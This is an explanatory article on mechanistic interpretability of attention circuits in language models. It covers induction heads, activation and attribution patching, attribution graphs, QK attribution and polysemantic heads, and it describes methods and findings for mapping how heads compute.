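# Attention circuits behind reasoning in large language models: how complete the maps are and what they show about safety

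## What an attention circuit is

An attention circuit is a small set of a language model's attention heads, together with the connections between them, that researchers think performs a particular task, such as recalling the city in which a landmark stands. Attention heads copy information from one place in a text to another. A large model has thousands of them. Their functions develop as training adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts text well; engineers don't assign them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal workings to recover the algorithms it runs, which includes finding out what the heads do. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would help explain the safety problems of existing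 models and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

### From prompt to prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most large language models. A competent model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An uncommon word like "Eiffel" may be one token or several, depending on the model. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vocabulary of possible tokens had about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied.

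From then on, the model keeps a running vector for each token position, and these vectors are called the residual stream. Each has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, and 16,384 in the largest model described in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block (several heads side by side) and an MLP block. Both blocks read the residual stream and add their output to it. Because they only add, what a head writes in layer 3 is still there in layer 30 unless another component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

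The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention heads move information between positions. In the Eiffel prompt, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, where the token "of" alone gives no indication of Paris. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced how the information typically gets there by intervening on the attention links between positions. Applied to the Eiffel prompt, its account is that early MLP blocks add many facts about the Eiffel Tower to the vector at "Tower", the last token of the subject. Information from the relation, "is in the city of", reaches the last position. Heads at that position then extract from the "Tower" vector the attribute that fits the relation.

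After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Paris" has the highest probability.

### Inside one head

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices. Two of them produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the position that receives information and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each position that might supply it. The better the query and key line up, the more attention position $i$ pays to position $j$:

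$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The head scores every position up to and including the current one, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds to the current position a weighted average of what it reads from these positions. $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in GPT-2 small), and dividing by its square root only keeps the scores in a workable range.

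The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, since $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. The same holds for the other two, which always appear as $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into two halves:

- the QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head attends;
- the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies from there and how that changes the receiving position.

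The word "circuit" is slightly misleading here, because the QK and OV circuits are halves of a single head, not circuits in the wider sense. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) still uses the notation, with some matrices transposed, and explains that $W_{QK}$ takes in two positions and gives a score, while $W_{OV}$ takes in a vector and gives another vector. In a model with a 768-number stream, both are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$. Each head therefore reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the stream, so two heads can easily use separate parts of it and never interact.

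The split causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues could see in models with one layer and no MLP blocks. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at" to help complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What the head copies depends only on "keep", so it must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely in both places. This also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found errors of this sort, which a user who saw only the model's output would have had trouble explaining.

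### How one head reads what another wrote

Some computations need more than one attention head. The standard example of two heads working together is induction. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the model predicts B. For example, if a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again some sentences later, the model predicts "Lovelace" (taking each name as one token).

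A head in the first layer cannot solve this by matching alone. At the second "Ada", it would have to attend to "Lovelace", but the vector for "Lovelace" does not yet contain any information about which word came before it. The solution takes two layers. In the earlier layer, a head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at "Lovelace" now also encodes that "Ada" preceded it. In the later layer, a second head, the induction head, forms its query from the current token, "Ada", and its keys from what the first head wrote. The query matches the key at "Lovelace", so the head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

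*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the mechanism into five computations: the first head attends to the previous token and copies it, and the second head reads from the right parts of the stream, finds the match and copies the result. The reading step connects the two heads, and a circuit includes such connections as well as the heads themselves. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries (Q-composition) or the content that it copies (V-composition). Someone who examined only the first head would see that it attends one token back but could not guess what that was for.

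The evidence for this mechanism is good in small models. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models, and the heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text could not help. Their map still had gaps, even though a two-layer model with no MLP blocks is about as easy a case as the field has. A bug in their software had distorted the diagram of which heads read from which, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

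The case is weaker for bigger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They asked whether induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) has since reported the same basic mechanism in six masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In these models, some induction heads match on the previous token and others on the next one. The matching term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention scores of the selected heads, while every other term contributed less than 2.4.

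### A causal claim about a behaviour

Most of this research uses the definition of a circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a part of that graph that is responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, Wang and colleagues switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical deduction in models of up to 27 billion parameters, notes that definitions vary between papers and adopts this one. Other researchers build the graph from features instead of whole heads. Features are directions in a model's activations that each represent a single concept.

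Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which in this example is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. To switch a head off, they replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information that distinguishes the two people but keeps the grammar.

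These details are part of what Wang and colleagues claim, which is that these heads account for most of the model's ability to pick the right name on sentences of this kind, compared with sentences whose names have been scrambled. Different sentences or a different comparison could give a different set of heads, and the same heads may also do unrelated things in other contexts (such heads are called polysemantic). The claim also depends on the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running while studying the heads. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. An attention circuit therefore describes what the heads contribute while the rest of the model stays in place.

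An attention pattern, the table of weights $A_{ij}$ often drawn as a heat map, is much weaker evidence because it shows where a head attends but not whether that affects the output. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found some heads that attend to the correct name and raise its score, and others that attend to the same name and lower it. Attention patterns alone would not distinguish the two kinds.

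Heads also often attend strongly to tokens from which they copy almost nothing. An induction head that finds no match, for example, attends to the first token of the text and adds very little. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token generally draws heavy attention, although its value vectors, the content a head would copy, are much smaller than those of other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) measured how common this pattern is among heads in the Llama 3.1 family and found that it increases with model size, from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. These figures suggest that an attention heat map of a large model mostly shows heads that are adding very little.

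Probes fall short for a different reason. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the model, but later components may not use it. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer, has the same limitation. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening unit of a university course on interpretability, gives the example of "Miles Davis plays the", where the early readings run from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet". It also discusses models that translate from French to Chinese and whose middle layers, read this way, yield English words. The models could be translating by way of English, or training on mostly English text could have biased the unembedding matrix towards English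 tokens. The course material stresses that these readings provide no causal evidence that the model uses the English. Getting such evidence requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes, for instance by activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt.

### The scale of the problem

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) compares the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit with that total. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers, and the 405-billion-parameter model has 16,128. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs in which a head could read from a head in an earlier layer, and the 70-billion-parameter model has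 nearly 13 million.

Heads are also harder to count as separate units in the larger models. To save memory, Llama 3 has only 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so each head in the 70-billion-parameter model has its own query and output matrices but shares its key and value matrices with seven others. This makes the model's 5,120 heads less independent of one another than the 144 in GPT-2 small.

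A circuit of 26 heads, worked out by hand for one type of sentence in a 2019 model, falls far short of explaining how a large model reasons. How complete are the maps researchers have drawn since, both of single tasks and of whole models? Given how complete they are, what can we conclude from them about a model's safety, such as whether it will reason reliably on new inputs or whether it is pursuing an aim its developers never intended?

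## How researchers find the heads that matter

To map a circuit, researchers first have to identify which of a model's heads are causally important, meaning that intervening on a head's output changes the answer. A large effect shows that a head is important, but researchers have to work out separately what it does.

### Activation patching

The standard intervention is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model on two prompts. The clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to the answer of interest, "Paris". The corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", is nearly the same but has a different answer, "Rome".

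1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the one stored from the clean run. The later layers then work with the replaced values.

The effect of the patch is the share of the lost logit difference (here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome") that it brings back:

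$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6. Patching one head raises the difference on the corrupted prompt from −2 to 1, which restores 3/6, or half, of the gap. Researchers rank the heads by repeating the patched run for each one.

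The effects in such a ranking don't have to add up to 1. If one head only passes on information from another, patching either of them may restore half the gap, and patching both may still restore only half.

Researchers can also run the test in the opposite direction, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) do in *AtP*. They start from the clean prompt, insert one output from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. The direction can change which heads look important. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both look important. Corrupting either one in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still works, so neither looks important. If the answer needs both heads, the results are reversed.

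### Choosing the comparison

Patching can only reveal a head whose output differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above should be completed with a city, so a head that detects this probably has much the same output in each, and patching it does nothing. The same head might appear important if one of the prompts were replaced with "The Eiffel Tower is made of".

Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of swapping in other words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand as a reference. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, swapping names detected one of the three main name movers (heads that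 copy the right name to the end of the sentence), and noise detected none. Noise did detect one of the two heads that register a repeated name, while swapping detected neither.

Noise also made one of those repeated-name heads look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had shown that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda examined its attention pattern and found that the noise had largely wiped out its usual behaviour. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, in which case some of the measured effects would not reflect how the model normally works. They call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping words instead of adding noise.

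The choice of measure also affects which heads researchers find. With swapped names, the logit difference detected both of the heads that lower the right name's score, while probability detected only one. This is probably because the right answer already has a low probability on the corrupted prompt, so a head that lowers it further can change it only slightly.

Instead of patching in a value from a matched prompt, researchers can simply switch a head off, which they call ablation. There are three common ways to do it:

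- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over many prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the head's output on another prompt, as activation patching does.

The choice of ablation method matters for a head that writes almost the same vector on every prompt. Later layers may rely on that constant, so zero ablation can do a lot of damage and make the head look important for the task. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, so the head no longer looks important. Resample ablation also leaves it in place, and it uses a value that the model really produces, which zeros and averages may not be. The choice doesn't always change the conclusion, though. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation on five models of two to four billion parameters, then repeated their experiments with mean ablation and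 reached the same conclusions.

### Patching connections

Patching a head's output changes the input that every later component receives, so the result doesn't show which of them used it. Path patching tests a single connection. In the induction circuit, for example, an earlier head records which token came before "Lovelace", and the induction head uses that record in its keys. To test this link, researchers run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt and store all the head outputs. They then rerun the clean prompt with the earlier head's output taken from the corrupted prompt and every other head held at its clean value, and record the induction head's resulting keys. Finally, they run the clean prompt once more, give the induction head those keys, and recompute everything after it. The connection matters if the score for "Lovelace" falls.

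Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards through GPT-2 small. They began with the heads that directly affect the output scores, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time and found only part of the same circuit. They concluded that finding the rest required both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

Attention knockout cuts links between token positions instead. Researchers set the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that weight zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* used this method on all the heads in several neighbouring layers at once. If blocking the link from the last position to "Tower" makes "Paris" less likely, information must normally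 cross that link in those layers, but the experiment doesn't identify which heads carry it.

### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Each patch needs its own forward pass, a full run of the model over the prompt. This is manageable for GPT-2 small, but patching each of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a hundred pairs of prompts would take more than half a million passes. Testing every possible connection between heads would take nearly 13 million passes for each pair of prompts. Testing individual neurons would take even more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion MLP neurons to test in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron counts separately at each position.

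Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these experiments with an estimate. Write $a$ for a head's output in the run that researchers want to alter, $a'$ for its output on the other prompt, and $M$ for the measure, such as the logit difference. The true effect of the patch is $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$, and the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes as each number in the head's output changes slightly. The formula assumes that this rate stays constant from $a$ to $a'$. One backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, gives the gradients for all components at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every head on a pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues use the scores as a filter and then patch the highest-ranked components directly. Patching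 removes components that the estimate overrates, but it can't recover those that the estimate wrongly puts near zero.

They found two common ways for that to happen. One is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a head can attend to only two tokens and scores the first higher by 8. The softmax then gives the first token a weight of 0.9997. If patching in a query or key from the other prompt changed the difference in scores from 8 to −2, that weight would fall to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of about 0.0003, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.003. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For all queries and keys together,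 this adds less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the right answer's score by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate overstates the reduction by 10%, the total shrinks to 0.01 and the component falls far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

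Later work suggests that much of the error arises further downstream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write $\delta = a' - a$ and expand the error as

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ and so measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. They found that this curvature depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. In three families of models, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two had almost no correlation. Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors of over 750%, which was worse than leaving it alone.

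Zhang and Wang therefore compute the quadratic term for the whole network. They divide its size by the size of the linear estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate itself, and they correct only the components with high scores. A version that makes the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on 70-billion-parameter models, where researchers most need an approximation.

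### Two replacements for the plain gradient

Edge attribution patching applies the same kind of estimate to connections. To score the link from a component $u$ to a later component $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. If the gradient happens to be zero, so is the score, however much the link matters. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) deals with this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. The combined method is known as EAP-IG:

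$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $s$ and $s'$ are the input vectors of those prompts. The blends lie on a straight line between the two inputs, and $m = 5$ blends are enough in practice. In the two-token example, averaging the slope over score differences of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives an estimated drop in attention of 0.75, much closer to the true 0.88 than the earlier estimate of 0.003. But the blends are artificial inputs, and the model may not treat them as it treats real text.

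*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps attribution patching's formula but replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The method starts from the measure at the output and works back through the layers, dividing each component's share among its inputs by rules meant to keep the total constant. To make this possible, the rules treat several nonlinear parts of the model as fixed, including the attention weights. Relevance patching needs no more passes than attribution patching.

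Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 for attribution patching to 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention. This may be partly because relevance patching treats attention weights as constant, so it misses any effect a head has on the answer by changing a later head's attention. The first head in an induction circuit affects the answer in this way.

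Li and Subramani found that scores from EAP-IG and relevance patching agreed only weakly, although both methods are meant to approximate activation patching. This is a good reason to check the most important heads in any automatically found circuit with activation patching itself.

### Features as the units

All of these methods can rank whole heads, but a head may do several unrelated jobs. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, build their maps from features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

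Researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. It has many features (up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku), but the training pushes it to use only a few at a time, so each is more likely to represent one recognisable concept. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a replacement model.

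The replacement model only approximates the original and often predicts a different token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust it for the prompt they are studying. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values in the original model. The adjusted model then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features capture the right mechanism, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

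With these parts frozen, the influence of one feature on another is linear. The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of the heads. Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, at the price of about 20% of the behaviour that it explains. They then strengthen or suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

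Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

Frozen attention patterns are the bigger problem for attention circuits, because the graph includes what the heads copy (the OV circuits) but leaves out what determines where they attend (the QK circuits). Ameisen and colleagues show this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directs an induction head to "Sally".

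They had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)" in the question but left out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They found three features by hand that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these mattered, but they could only guess at much of the mechanism. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

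Analyzing how attention patterns form, instead of holding them fixed, is hard because each attention score depends on both a query and a key, so its causes are pairs of features. If a hundred features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head.

### Tracing why a head attends

Some newer methods address this gap. One trains a replacement for the attention layers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that uses no replacement model. It starts from one head that attends from one position to another and looks for the earlier components that caused it to do so.

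The method works because the attention score breaks down exactly into small parts. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits the head's QK circuit into pairs of directions, with $u_k$ on the query side and $v_k$ on the key side. Leaving out the constant scaling, the score for attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

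where $\sigma_k$ is the weight of each pair. Because $x_i$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs, each combination of an earlier component and a direction makes its own contribution to the score, and Franco and colleagues call these contributions candidate signals. The tracing then goes as follows:

1. Choose a head and the two positions that it links.
2. Split the residual stream at the receiving position into the outputs of all earlier components.
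3. Project each output onto each query direction to get the candidate signals. Do the same on the key side, for all the positions that compete for the head's attention.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients through the softmax. Remove them from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals explain why the head attended where it did. To build a whole circuit, Franco and colleagues start from the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and repeat the procedure on each head they reach, moving back through the layers until nothing is left to trace. For name completion, they set the threshold at 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. In a 15-token prompt, the threshold is about 17%.

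The method needs only one forward pass on one prompt, and researchers don't have to choose a corrupted prompt. Franco and colleagues applied it to three models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and used a fourth, the multilingual mGPT, to compare name completion in four languages. In Gemma-2 2B, the average name-completion circuit had 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 using the method's predecessor. They also had a language model write a short description of each signal. In GPT-2 small, for example, one signal marked the "second item in a parallel pair", which identifies the right name in sentences that mention it second. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, which was the largest of the first three models and the hardest to label.

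Removing the signals is designed to change where a head attends, but it may not change the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested this on name completion and found that removing the signals affected performance far more than removing random ones. The threshold is still a rule of thumb, and a lower one gives a larger circuit. ACC++ also can't show why an MLP block wrote a signal, so the trace ends wherever a head's attention depends on one of these blocks. Attribution graphs have the opposite gap, since they break MLP blocks down into features but take the attention patterns as given.

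## What a single attention head computes

A circuit map also has to describe what each important head does. Ablation is a poor guide because switching off a head with several functions disrupts all of them, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out. Researchers usually infer a head's function by observing it on the task they are studying, then give it a label such as "name mover". The label may fit that task but poorly describe what the head does on ordinary text.

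In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku using Anthropic's interactive tool of the same name, which lets researchers examine a head across a broad sample of text instead of a handful of chosen prompts. They conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

### Why a head attends where it does

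To describe a head's function, researchers need to know what it is matching when it attends from one token to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a method for this called QK attribution. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few features:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_{im} f_m + b + e_i$$

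Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $a_{im}$ is how active it is at position $i$, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the error, meaning whatever the features miss. Putting this sum into the attention score for both positions gives

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_{im}\, a_{jn}\,\left(f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n\right) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the sum pairs a query feature, at the position that receives information, with a key feature, at the position that supplies it. Suppose the query feature has activity 3, the key feature has activity 2, and the head's weights give the pair a value of 0.5. The pair then adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Researchers rank the pairs by the size of their terms and read the labels of the largest ones. OV attribution does the same for what the head copies, pairing a feature at the attended token with a feature that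 the head writes.

The terms add up exactly to the score, but some of the score may come from error terms that nobody can interpret. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so part of the score can come from the distance between them rather than from any feature.

Kamath and colleagues returned to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which their earlier attribution graphs could not explain because those graphs froze the attention patterns. They found that the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The experiment required altering roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, they think because other heads take over when some stop attending. When they froze the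 attention of the heads they were not altering, fewer than half as many were enough.

They also asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, expecting it to work out the colour first and then compare, but found no clear evidence that it did. One set of heads attends from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished the correct sum 18+5=23 from the incorrect 18+6=23, so a label based only on the banana prompts would have been too narrow.

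### Four heads on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues used these attributions on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The easiest to understand was an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one ending in "gleam", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though there is no earlier "gleam" to match. QK attribution pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy a word.

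Other induction heads in the model match words with their translations, words with their opposites, or "aunt" with "uncle". These looser matches are more common in the middle layers, while induction heads in early layers often match exact repeats. Researchers commonly search for induction heads by measuring attention on exact repeats, which can miss the heads that make looser matches.

The second head, in an early layer, had already appeared in Anthropic's research on how the model tracks line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues saw it do two other things on ordinary text. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". To check whether these three behaviours were distinct, they applied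 principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in each.

This head's attributions for years paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the next three digits, which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this cutoff, so a map that described the head as joining the two parts of a year would be wrong for 1987.

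Kamath and colleagues found that the answer-selection head picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the text on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The head also helps the model classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key features mark some content as relevant, the query features indicate that the model is about to produce that content, and the OV circuit copies it.

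Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, very general function rather than many that look alike. The features involved differ completely between tasks, which suggests many functions. But when they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, it ended up close to other features that mark relevant content, although these features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. The head therefore treats them as similar. They aren't fully convinced, since they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

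The last head mostly attends between places, people and teams, and the pattern made little sense until Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences. In these, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in one country, when one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% if the city were picked at random.

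The head's weights explain the result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for foreign ones. The head therefore suppresses attention between related things, such as a country and its own cities.

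On real text, however, many examples did not clearly fit this description. One showed that the attended token alone can be misleading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. When the other African countries were used as replacements, the median was 0.27. Luger and colleagues regard same-set suppression as only part of what the head does, even with places.

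### Several jobs in one head, or one job in several heads

The line-width head is polysemantic because it does three unrelated jobs. Many MLP neurons are also polysemantic, but unlike a head, a neuron can only multiply one fixed output vector by a number. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, it writes the same vector in both cases, and later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two. The neuron is then in superposition with those other neurons.

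A head can write in many directions. It could put information about years in one direction and information about line width in another, and later components could read either without using the output of any other head. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this is true of their line-width head. If there is no superposition, researchers mapping a model can split heads one at a time, but otherwise they have to analyse several together.

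Anthropic's researchers have become more cautious about how common superposition across heads is. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported "significant evidence" for it in *Progress on Attention*. They trained replacements for attention layers in which each feature could draw on several heads, and compared them with versions limited to one head per feature. The limited versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and their features more often attended between unrelated tokens. Luger and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same people, still suspect that superposition occurs but say there is no confirmed example in a real large language model. The two positions are compatible, since a replacement may do better with several heads per feature simply because those heads have similar functions, as induction heads do, even if each can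 be understood on its own.

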